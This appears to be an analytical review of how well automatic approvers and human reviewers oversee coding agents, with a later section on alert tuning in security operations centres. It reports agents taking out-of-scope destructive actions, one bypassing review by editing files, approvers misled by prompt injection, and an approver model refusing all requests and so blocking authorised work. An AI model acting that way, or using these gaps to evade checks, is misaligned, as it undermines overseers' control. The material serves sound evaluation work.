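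The main direct evidence comes from interviews with 17 developers, most of whom used coding agents every day, in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026). Some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. The researchers conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and Passi is an author of both papers. Interviews can reveal shortcuts, but they can't establish that anyone's skill declined.

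The most concrete evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors who began using AI routinely. In examinations without AI, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in 28.4% of cases before the change and 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this only as a warning sign, because it was a single before-and-after study and something else could have changed in the meantime.

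A newer trial didn't find the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before AI and 30.0% after its removal. The change in the odds of finding one plausibly lay between an 18% fall and an 11% rise. In the earlier study the odds fell by about 27%, so the Norwegian result is evidence against a loss that large, though the two studies counted different growths. It can't rule out a smaller loss, or one that takes years to appear. Most of the doctors did only about 100 to 300 examinations with AI.

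Neither study closely matches the use of coding agents. A doctor using this software still examines the bowel by hand, while a programmer who delegates a task may not write any of the code, so programmers might lose skill faster. But delegation would be the cause of that loss, and keeping the prompts wouldn't prevent the loss, because clicking "yes" on a routine test run gives a programmer almost no practice in finding bugs.

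Mitchell and colleagues also list approval fatigue from frequent prompts as a problem. They recommend that agents ask only about decisions that need human judgement and group related actions for review. To preserve skill, they suggest that people regularly do the underlying work without AI and rotate between tasks. They also propose testing reviewers with planted errors. A team that cuts its prompts could repeat such a test every few months, using errors subtle enough that reviewers must understand the code to find them. If reviewers were losing skill, the share of errors they catch would fall.

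## Measuring what an automatic approver lets through

When an automatic approver answers most of the permission requests, the share of harmful actions that go ahead depends mainly on how often the approver misses them. Published miss rates for these systems range from under 1% to over 90%, and both extremes come from tests of Codex's Auto-review. In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI reported that Auto-review missed 0.7% of a set of prompt-injection cases. In November, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported that it approved 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. OpenAI had changed the reviewing model in between, but that probably explains little of a gap this large. The two tests used different actions and defined harmful actions differently.

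In most tests of an automatic approver, researchers collect actions, label the ones it should block, have it judge them all, and count the harmful actions it allowed and the harmless ones it blocked. The result depends largely on which actions the researchers collect and how they label them.

### The developers' tests

Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of their own approvers in spring 2026. Anthropic then had two outside companies test auto mode. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions in material that the agents read while working.

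| Test | Dangerous cases | What made a case count as dangerous | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real actions | 52 overeager actions by Claude Code | An employee refused the action, or someone flagged it later | 17% |
| Anthropic, synthetic | 1,000 attempted data leaks | Anthropic generated them as leaks | 5.7% |
| OpenAI, overeager actions | Synthetic; number not published | OpenAI designed them to be dangerous | 9.7% |
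| OpenAI, prompt injection | Synthetic; number not published | OpenAI designed them as attacks | 0.7% |
| Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks; number not published | Apollo designed them as attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes |
| Trajectory Labs | 72 scenarios, 10 attempts at each | The attack would have caused irreversible harm | 0 of 720 |

Anthropic's 17% miss rate comes from 9 misses among 52 actions. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval also doesn't account for bias in how Anthropic collected the actions. A harmful action that nobody noticed couldn't enter the set, and if such actions are also harder for a model to recognise, the true miss rate is above 17%.

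In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user might write "Clean up the PR", and the agent then tries to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the force-push but doesn't authorise it. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the approver's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

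The 5.7% figure is more precise statistically, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. But that interval accounts only for chance, and the leaks Anthropic generated may differ from those agents cause in practice. OpenAI used synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous situations to test with.

OpenAI's 0.7% miss rate covers three kinds of prompt injection: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside server. A footnote gives the rate for all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, as 9.8%, which is 14 times as high. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed the added cases because they weren't serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. If that's right, the cases shouldn't have been counted as dangerous. Researchers who judge how serious a case is after seeing the reviewer's answer will tend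 to excuse its misses and are less likely to look for cases it caught by luck.

OpenAI also reported a 96.1% catch rate on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, which counts a case as caught if the reviewer would reject any of the agent's actions in it. This is an easier standard than judging each action correctly. If a reviewer caught only 48% of harmful actions and its mistakes were independent, it would reject at least one of five harmful actions in 96% of cases (1 − 0.52^5). One rejection may be enough to stop an attack that needs all five steps, but it comes too late if an earlier step already leaked a password.

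In red-teaming, OpenAI found that people and AI systems could mislead Auto-review into approving commands. OpenAI also doesn't claim that Auto-review protects against a scheming model, one that strategically hides its intentions.

The Trajectory Labs result is the best in the table but the least informative about the approver. It counts attacks that succeeded against the whole system, and the Claude models resisted nearly all of them without help. With the permission checks off, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, or about 2 times in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720 attempts. That left auto mode almost nothing to stop, so an approver that allowed everything would have scored nearly as well. The 720 attempts also weren't independent tests, because each of the 72 scenarios was tried ten times. Even if the 72 scenarios were independent of each other, zero successes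 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

The same test is more informative about Codex, because the attacks often worked on its model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with the sandbox and approvals off and in 5.83% under Auto-review, or roughly 137 and 42 of 720. The protected setup reduced successful attacks by about 69%, though the test doesn't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's. Anthropic commissioned this comparison with its competitor, and OpenAI had already released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

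The attacks in such a test are also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can keep trying new ones. About three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works against auto mode 80% of the time.

### Cleaning up the wrong files

The highest miss rates come from tests without an attacker. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AmPermBench from 128 ordinary requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary in how precisely they name the target. For example, one is to "cancel the stale job job-dev-4812-a", while a vaguer one refers to "the stale jobs" for a range of ticket numbers. Permitted and forbidden targets appear side by side with similar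 names.

The researchers ran Claude Code in auto mode as of April 2026, and the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. A fixed policy defined which targets each request authorised, and Claude Opus labelled each action as inside or outside those targets. A person checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44. Reversing the other six would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

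| | Out-of-scope actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the approver reviewed | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits that skipped the approver | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

The 81% miss rate is a share of the 142 out-of-scope actions, not of all 253 actions. Some of the misses occurred because auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project folder, and such edits made up 93 of the 253 actions (36.8%). The benchmark kept its lists of jobs and stored files in that folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing a stored file, it edited the list instead, which had the same effect without any review.

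How much this gap matters elsewhere depends on what a project folder contains. In a typical web application, it contains mostly source code, and a user can undo a bad edit through version control. Some teams also keep their live servers' settings there, and a change to those settings that takes effect automatically can do damage before anyone looks at it. The benchmark probably exaggerates the gap for most users, because the agent often had trouble finding the normal tools.

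The first row of the table is more worrying. The approver blocked 29.7% of the out-of-scope actions it reviewed and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so it did no better than blocking 30% of actions at random. Some of the false blocks were repeats, because the agent sometimes retried a blocked command in smaller pieces and each piece counted separately. Still, the approver was no more discerning when the stakes were higher. For targets in shared or production systems, its overall catch rate rose from 12% to 25%, but its false-block rate rose from 9% to 35%.

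Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They designed AmPermBench as a stress test in which the permitted scope is hard to work out, while Anthropic's 52 actions came from its employees' normal work. A team can't use either figure to estimate how often the approver will fail on the team's requests unless it knows how many of those requests resemble each set.

### Rules that nobody had stated

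Yang and colleagues ran the same 128 AmPermBench requests through the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. They also ran 244 cases with prompt injections, but those produced no out-of-scope actions, so all the misses come from the AmPermBench requests. An answer key listed the permitted targets for each task, and an action that named any other target was labelled out of scope, so the labels didn't depend on a model's judgement.

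| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Readers can't rank the three approvers by these figures, because each one judged only its own agent's actions. Codex's reviewer also judged commands inside the sandbox, which it normally doesn't examine. Results vary between runs as well. Claude Code's approver judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

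The study's most important finding is that 132 of the 143 actions labeled out of scope broke only rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of any earlier command. For example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention ownership. The agent proposes to delete someone else's files, the approver allows it, and the action counts as a miss.

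An approver may still be at fault for breaking a rule it never received, because Anthropic's own instructions tell auto mode to treat everything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. An approver that followed this instruction strictly would have blocked many of these actions, along with many authorised ones that looked the same.

*SudoBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell permitted cases from forbidden ones, although it tests agents rather than separate approvers. It pairs permitted and forbidden cases that look identical unless the model receives information about who authorised what. Without that information, models got both cases right in only 5.8% of pairs. When the permitted scope is unclear, only asking the user can resolve it, which adds back some of the oversight load the approver was supposed to remove.

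Yang and colleagues tested whether the missing rules caused the errors by adding one sentence to each request and having the approvers judge the same recorded actions again. For a file cleanup, the added sentence might allow the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belong to the user alex and the component auth.

| Product | Missed, before and after | Authorised actions blocked, before and after |
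|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67%, then 8% | 42%, then 2% |
| Codex | 92%, then 20% to 26% in two runs | 10%, then 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80%, then 20% | 29%, then 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which an approver can't achieve just by being stricter. Giving approvers more facts without the rule didn't help. When the researchers ran a common procedure with nine models, the average miss rate was 58% with the standard input, 62% with the output of earlier commands added, and 59% with both that output and each target's current owner and status added. Knowing that a file belongs to someone else helps only if the request limits the agent to the user's own files.

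Once the request stated the rule, adding command output cut the models' average miss rate from 9% to 2%. The difference was largest for cancelling jobs, where the command may contain only a number and the owner's name appears in an earlier listing. Even with the rule, the models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without that listing, compared with 4% when they had it. Anthropic withholds command output from auto mode's approver because an attacker could plant instructions in it. This probably makes the approver better at resisting prompt injection but worse at recognising who owns a job, so a team that tested only one of these threats would miss either the benefit or the harm.

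In some of Codex's remaining misses, the reviewer recognised that an action was poorly authorised, but its policy allowed the action anyway. The reviewer rates how well the user has authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with the rules stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because it considered the effect small or reversible. OpenAI built Auto-review to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, so it may have intended these approvals. A company that wants no unauthorised changes should count them as misses.

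The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Real users would forget a rule or get one wrong, and the study didn't test what happens then. Some independent evidence does support writing limits down. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested approver models on synthetic actions and gave them explicit boundaries, written as examples of what each rule does and doesn't cover. The catch rate rose by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points on all 23 models available for the comparison, and false alarms fell on 21. For one model, unnecessary interruptions fell from 30.6% to 4.8% of 252 harmless actions. Beno works for a vendor, Agent Approve, and has released the data so others can check it.

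Stating the limits had an even larger effect on the agents. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 requests with the added sentence, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. A team with high miss rates might therefore gain more by giving its agent clearer limits than by buying a better approver.

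### Harm that the command doesn't show

An approver with a clear rule can still miss harm if, like a user at a permission prompt, it sees the command but not its effect. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a harmless twin with the same request and command; only the tool's code differs. The labels are unusually reliable because the researchers wrote the harm into one version and left it out of the other.

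Without an approver, 71.6% of tasks ended in harm. With auto mode, 62.7% did, and auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins. The researchers used Anthropic's program and rules with other companies' models as the agent and the approver, so the setup differed somewhat from the product Anthropic sells. A stricter approver did no better at telling harmful tasks from their harmless twins. One that read the whole conversation reduced harm to 17.6% of tasks but blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins.

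The researchers' own system, Caper, runs each command in a disposable copy of the project with the network off, reports what changed to a model, and undoes everything if the model rejects the changes. It reduced the share of tasks with harm to 7.8% and blocked only 1.0% of the twins. Caper can't undo effects outside the container, and a malicious program could detect the monitoring and delay its harmful actions. But the result suggests that text-only approvers fail on these tasks mainly because the text doesn't contain the information they need.

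Mistaking the share of tasks that end in harm for a miss rate can make an approver look good. On SABER, a set of 682 tasks with other kinds of harm, 14.8% ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 19.7% with no approver. Both figures are shares of all tasks, including many where the agent did nothing dangerous, so the 14.8% isn't comparable to Anthropic's 17% miss rate. About three-quarters of the harm remained under auto mode, although this estimate is rough because the two setups ran the agent in different programs.

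### Fewer misses through refusing to answer

An approver's miss rate means little without its false-block rate. For example, when Yang and colleagues replaced the model in Claude Code's approver with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24, which looks like a large improvement.

The stronger model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the approver's second stage. Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block, so the refusals counted as catches, but they also blocked authorised work. On 224 authorised actions from the prompt-injection tasks, false blocks rose from 23 to 134, or from 10% to 60%. Someone who saw only the misses would have recommended the upgrade. For Codex and Qwen Code, where the stronger models did answer, misses didn't fall.

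False-block rates also depend on labels that may be wrong. OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved, which implies a false-block rate of 0.9%. But users approve nearly everything, so some of those blocks may have been correct. Anthropic doesn't explain how it established that the tool calls used to calculate its 0.4% false-block rate were all harmless.

### Giving up catches for fewer false alarms

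Developers sometimes accept more misses on purpose. Auto mode's second stage does this, as the earlier arithmetic on its flags showed, and OpenAI made the same choice for a model that reviews code changes. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI's researchers explain that programmers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They therefore accepted a modestly lower catch rate so that more of its comments would be right. The model should comment only when the expected value is positive:

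chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that finding a bug saves 60 minutes, checking the model's comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10. The comment is then worth making if the model assigns at least a 21% probability (15/70) to the bug being real. If finding the bug saves ten hours, 2.5% is enough. A single threshold will therefore be too strict for serious bugs or too lax for trivial ones.

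The right threshold also depends on who else is checking. If a human reviewer would find half of these bugs anyway, a correct comment saves only 30 minutes on average, and the model should comment only when the probability that it is correct is at least 37.5%. Without the human reviewer, the threshold should be 21%. A team that reduces human review but keeps the old threshold will miss bugs worth reporting.

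More false alarms are usually acceptable from an approver for an agent's actions than from a code reviewer, because a false block normally makes the agent retry once and takes none of the user's time.

OpenAI's evidence is better on false alarms than on misses. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that many were useful, but this figure excludes bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI also measured how many known bugs the reviewer caught, but acknowledges that the set contains only issues people had already identified. Anthropic's 52 actions have the same limitation. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix. This measure is more relevant because it can reveal bugs that everyone had missed, but they give no figures.

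### How to run a test

A team that wants to know what its own approver lets through can avoid most of these problems by working in this order:

1. Choose the test distribution. It should include routine requests from the team's own logs, vague requests and attacks, with a separate result for each. An approver that misses 1% of attacks and 80% of out-of-scope actions would score 9% on a set that is nine-tenths attacks and 72% on one that is one-tenth attacks. The wording of the requests matters too. Qu (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, found that Claude Code never overstepped when the test prompt stated the permitted scope, but did so in 17.1% of the same scenarios without that statement.

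2. Fix the labels before running the approver. The labels should record who authorised what, whether the approver could have known it, and how serious an action must be to count. Where possible, a program should check the outcome. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote such checks by hand for 69 kinds of task, comparing the system before and after each run, so they needed no model as a judge. Without any approver, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which an agent acted crossed a boundary. That is useful for collecting harmful actions but far too high to serve as a base rate for normal work.

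3. Count the actions that bypass the check. If a share s of harmful actions never reaches the approver and it misses a share m of the rest, the overall miss rate is s + (1 − s) × m. With Anthropic's 17% and a fifth of harmful actions bypassing review, the total would be about 34%. The bypassed actions may be less severe, particularly inside a sandbox.

4. Report both error rates, with the number of cases behind each. Refusals and timeouts belong in a separate column. If the true miss rate is around 10%, about 140 independent harmful cases are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a single miss.

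5. Keep a held-out set that the approver's developers never see. Anthropic used its 52 real actions to tune auto mode's first stage, so the results on them are probably somewhat flattering. Apollo's test was better in this respect. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic gave the approver more information about the project it was protecting, and Apollo then retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The approver caught about half of those it had previously missed and newly missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The published fall from 12% to 7% combines these attacks with the ones that Anthropic had seen. If the held-out attacks also started at 12%, their miss rate afterwards would be nearer 8%. Anthropic didn't report whether the changed approver also blocked more harmless actions.

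## Cutting alerts in security operations

Security teams were deciding which warnings a person needs to see long before coding agents existed. A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) defines a SOC's role as limiting the damage from attacks that get past other security controls, according to UKAuthority's *NCSC updates guidance on security operations centres*.

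Security operations start with events, which are log entries for activity such as logins, file transfers and programs starting. Detection rules check the events and raise an alert when something looks suspicious. A junior (tier 1) analyst examines the alert, a step called triage, and either closes it as harmless or escalates it to a more experienced analyst in tier 2 or 3. That analyst investigates and may cut the affected machine off from the network.

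Cyberrey's *From alert-driven SOCs to intelligence-driven security operations* (2026), an article from a security vendor, illustrates why triage is hard. A failed login from an odd location looks harmless, but the same login followed by a change of privileges and a large file transfer looks like an attack. The article also cites a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a training organisation, with 444 responses. In the survey, 86% of respondents named alerts from individual machines among the most common triggers for a response, 78% named automated alerts from the software that collects logs centrally, and 63% named evidence from threat hunting, in which analysts search the logs without waiting for an alert. An attack that raises no alert therefore has a fair chance of going unnoticed.

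### What each kind of cut can hide

A team can raise the threshold at which a rule fires, for example from three failed logins to ten. This hides an attacker who tries nine passwords and moves on to the next account. The team can also hide alerts below a certain severity, but this might hide an attack too. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) describes simulated attacks that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran against two organisations at their request. At the government organisation, the attack raised low- and medium-severity alerts, but thousands of false positives, some of higher severity, obscured them, and the SOC didn't respond. If the team had hidden everything below high severity, it would have kept some of the false positives and lost every alert that Starks describes from the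 attack.

Suppression means switching off a rule or adding an exception to it. A backup server that copies thousands of files every night will set off a rule about mass copying, so the team exempts the server. The exception is sensible, but if an attacker takes over that server, the rule will miss any mass copying they do from it. A team can also narrow its rules to known attack tools, so that they produce very few alerts. In a report on an exercise at a US federal agency, CISA (2024) found that this "known-bad" approach had made other techniques harder to detect.

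Teams usually choose which rules to suppress by how often they raise false alarms. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, recommends hard limits on false-positive rates when a team decides whether a rule is suitable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *No Metrics Are Better Than Bad Metrics in the SOC, Says NCSC*. A single limit for all rules seems too crude, though. Suppose a rule fires 50 times a year and only one alert is real, but that alert catches an intruder taking control of the whole network. At ten minutes per alert, checking them all would take about eight hours a year, which most organisations would gladly accept. Netskope's *Set, Triage, and Improve* (2022) points out that some alerts take more of an analyst's time than others, and recommends recording how alerts turn out before deciding what to tune.

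Grouping combines related alerts into one incident, so the analyst opens one item instead of 30. It is the mildest of these cuts because it discards nothing. But if the software groups an attacker's login with 29 harmless logins, the analyst may close all 30 after looking at the first few.

Automated triage software closes some alerts itself. Its mistakes are harder to notice than an analyst's because nobody opens the alerts it has closed.

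ITWeb Security Summit's *Addressing the 57% blind spot* (2026) reports findings by the security company Kaspersky that large portions of the data organisations collect never enter real-time detection. Kaspersky sells consulting that looks for such gaps, so it has a reason to find them. The gap is easy to overlook because data that no rule examines produces no alerts.

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

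Most of these cuts accept some missed attacks in return for fewer false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the classic argument for doing so. It argues that the false-alarm rate is the factor that limits an intrusion detector, contrary to what people had thought.

The argument uses Bayes' theorem. With b, c and f again standing for the base rate, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate:

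share of alerts that are real = b·c / [b·c + (1−b)·f]

Axelsson calls this share the Bayesian detection rate. In an invented example, an organisation has 1,000,000 events a day, 10 of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of malicious events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. The detector raises 9.9 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day, so roughly one alert in a thousand is real. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add 0.1 real alerts a day, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 false ones. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000, even with a perfect catch rate.

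The same theorem shows why grouping alerts can help. Each alert from this detector multiplies the odds of an attack by c/f, or 99. Starting from odds of 1 in 100,000, one alert raises the probability to about 0.1%, a second to 9% and a third to 91%. This is why a strange login, a change of privileges and a large transfer are treated as a single incident. But this calculation holds only if harmless causes trigger the three rules independently, and often they don't. For example, an administrator who works while travelling could trigger all three.

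Waiting for the third alert also gives an attacker time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is costly because most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It analyses waiting-time policies as a compromise.

### What a team with limited time finds

Now suppose the organisation tunes its detector to flag only 0.01% of harmless events, which lowers the catch rate to 80%. The team can examine 200 alerts a day. If there are more, it picks 200 at random. It recognises every real alert it opens.

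| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 99% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.01% |
| Alerts a day | about 10,010 | about 108 |
| Malicious events with no alert | 0.1 | 2 |
| Malicious events the team finds | 0.2 | 8 |

The team finds forty times as many malicious events as before, even though the detector misses twenty times as many. Anyone who judged the change by the detector's miss rate would have rejected it.

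Whether tuning helps a team find more malicious events depends on how many alerts the team can examine. A team that could examine all 10,010 alerts would find 9.9 malicious events before tuning and 8 after. Without tuning, a team would have to examine about 8,090 alerts a day to find 8. At ten minutes per alert and seven working hours a day, that takes about 190 analysts, compared with five for the 200 alerts left after tuning.

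A good ranking can also reverse the result. If the untuned detector ranked more than 81% of the real alerts in its top 200, the team would find more than 8 malicious events without any tuning. The ranking would then serve the same purpose as the tuning and would need the same testing.

The third exception is the one I'd expect teams to overlook most easily, because it concerns which events the tuned detector misses.

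A tuned detector that misses 20% of events at random will almost certainly still catch an attacker who leaves ten traces, but if it misses every use of one technique, an attacker who uses only that technique can carry on indefinitely. With the untuned detector, the overloaded team has a 2% chance of finding any single malicious event, but about an even chance of finding at least one after 35 events. Before accepting a tuned rule, a team should therefore check both its average catch rate and which techniques it no longer covers.

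### How well analysts judge the alerts they open

Analysts don't always recognise an attack when they open its alert. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alarms from that SOC and asked whether each pointed to a security problem. The employees were right 83% of the time but could hardly ever justify their answers correctly.

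The 83% accuracy figure counts correct dismissals as well as real threats caught, so it doesn't show what share of real threats were caught. If nine in ten alarms were false, someone who dismissed everything would be right 90% of the time. The figure also comes from only 12 people at one SOC, so it may not apply elsewhere. Because of the missing justifications, anyone who checks a closed alert later may not be able to tell from the record why the analyst closed it.

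Analysts often complain about false alarms, and may also habituate to them as users do to permission prompts. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) studied how SOC analysts regard the alarms their tools produce, and concluded that alarms analysts can interpret would reduce burnout and lead to better decisions. For instance, an analyst has to investigate an alert that reads "login from Brazil", but may need only seconds if it adds "user booked travel to Brazil". Adding context can reduce the work without removing any alerts. But the study was qualitative, so it can't establish how many attacks tired analysts miss.

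Some overload comes from queueing alone. A contributor to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends tracking analysts' capacity with Kingman's equation, which estimates how long work waits in a queue. For one analyst, it is approximately:

waiting time = u/(1−u) × variability × average time per alert

Here u is the share of the analyst's time spent on alerts. If alerts take ten minutes to handle and variability is 1, an alert waits about 23 minutes when the analyst is busy 70% of the time, 90 minutes at 90% and more than three hours at 95%. A modest cut in alerts can therefore shorten response times a lot in an overloaded centre but only a little in a quiet one. The equation describes only waiting, so it doesn't imply the contributor's other claim, that decision quality falls steeply above about 70%.

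### AI triage

If software can examine every alert, the limit of 200 a day no longer applies, and the case for tuning the detector weakens. For example, an AI system might read all 10,010 alerts from the untuned detector and pass on 1% of the false ones. If it recognises 90% of the real ones, analysts receive about 109 alerts, including 8.9 malicious events, slightly better than the tuned detector's 8. If it recognises 75%, they receive about 107 alerts, including 7.4 malicious events, which is worse. The AI cuts the analysts' alerts by 99% in both cases, so only its miss rate shows which result is better.

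Few studies seem to report both the time saved and the miss rate. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* reviews 119 records from 2015 to 2026, 87 of them core studies. It sorts them into filtering, triage, correlation and the use of generative AI to add context, and reports persistent research gaps.

Vendors publish the savings more readily. Ontinue's *Security Theatre* claims that in 2025 the company's automation resolved about 97% of customers' incidents and its experts spent time only on the other 3%. The automation follows fixed rules, so the 97% figure isn't evidence about language models. Nor is it evidence of safety without a count of the real attacks among those incidents. In a hypothetical year with 100,000 incidents, the automation would close 97,000, and if it wrongly closed one in every 5,000 of those, no analyst would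 look at about 19 attacks. Ontinue recommends that security chiefs focus on metrics from the 3%, but those metrics would exclude any attack that the automation wrongly closed.

Testing an AI system against analysts' past verdicts has a similar weakness. If an analyst once closed a real attack as harmless and the AI does the same, the test scores the AI as correct. Alerts from staged attacks make better test items because the team knows the correct verdict for each one. Those tests should include prompt injection attempts, since attackers can choose some of the text the AI reads, such as file names.

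### Metrics that reward closing alerts

According to Rapid7's *2022 planning metrics that matter and curtailing the cobra effect* (2022), the most common metrics in a security operations centre (SOC) are the number of issues closed and the average time to close them. In the article's example, analysts had an incentive to triage new issues quickly, so they accepted detections they could easily mark as false positives and rejected ones that took longer to investigate, even when the slower ones caught more real attacks. The metric was meant to speed up the work, but it increased the number of alerts and left the centre with a huge number of false alarms that analysts could quickly dismiss.

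Expel's *Mistakes to avoid when measuring SOC performance* (2017) recounts a milder case. Managers measured staff on the number of tickets they worked, so when a device had been offline for a week, staff wrote "Device still not connected" in the ticket and moved on. Both accounts are recollections from security vendors, but they describe the behaviour the NCSC warns about. Chismon argues that counting tickets or measuring the time to close them encourages staff to dismiss alerts instead of investigating, and that counting detection rules encourages staff to write bad ones. He says managers can still track ticket numbers to monitor the health of the service, but shouldn't report them outside the SOC and arguably shouldn't show them to the analysts.

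The escalation rate is just as easy to change. Networkers Home, a training company, teaches that a healthy SOC escalates 15% to 25% of tier 1 alerts. Suppose a SOC escalates 50 of 1,000 alerts, or 5%. If it suppresses 750 of the alerts it would have closed anyway, it escalates 50 of 250, or 20%. That is within the company's healthy range, but the analysts are escalating the same 50 alerts.

The company also sets a target of less than 10% for the false-positive rate, which it calculates as a share of alerts, not of harmless events. For the tuned detector in the example, that share is 93%, even though only 0.01% of harmless events raise an alert. To get below 10% while still catching 8 malicious events, the detector would have to raise less than one false alarm a day among a million events. A team that takes this target seriously will probably meet it by deleting every rule whose alerts aren't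 almost always correct.

According to Chismon, the only metric that shows a security operations centre works is whether it detects and responds to attacks in good time. Google Cloud warns against equating the time to detect an attack with the time to deal with an alert, because pushing analysts to deal with alerts faster helps attackers. The average time to detect also excludes undetected attacks, so it can rise when detection improves. If a centre detects eight attacks within an hour each and misses two, its average is at most an hour. If it had also detected those two, each after 60 days, the average would be about 12 days.

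Forrester's *An Actual Complete List Of SOC Metrics (And Your Path To DIY)* recommends reading metrics in pairs. If detection is fast but often wrong, for example, the team may be able to spend more time on each alert and be right more often. Neither metric covers attacks that raised no alert, so the team has to look for those separately.

### Staging an attack

Chismon notes in Help Net Security's *The metrics killing your SOC, and what to use instead* that real attacks that get past an organisation's other defences should be very rare, so a security operations centre may have almost no data for calculating its time to detect. He recommends staging attacks, either as red-team exercises, in which the attackers work covertly, or as purple-team exercises, in which they cooperate openly with the defenders. Red-team exercises are more realistic, but purple-team exercises can test more attack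 paths because the attackers don't spend time hiding.

In CISA's covert exercise, the red team gained control of the government organisation's network and reached sensitive systems without the SOC noticing. The organisation learned of the breach only when CISA told it, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). At the water organisation, three people clicked on a malicious link, and the SOC isolated their machines after 2, 10 and 20 minutes.

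Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig attributes the difference to tuning. In *The perfect SOC* (O'Flaherty, 2026), she says that both organisations faced comparable attacks and triggered similar alerts, but only the water organisation had a system tuned well enough for analysts to spot them. Her explanation fits the arithmetic of the capacity example. But the two organisations differed in many ways, so it is hard to credit any one cause, and CISA also blamed poor communication between departments at the government organisation.

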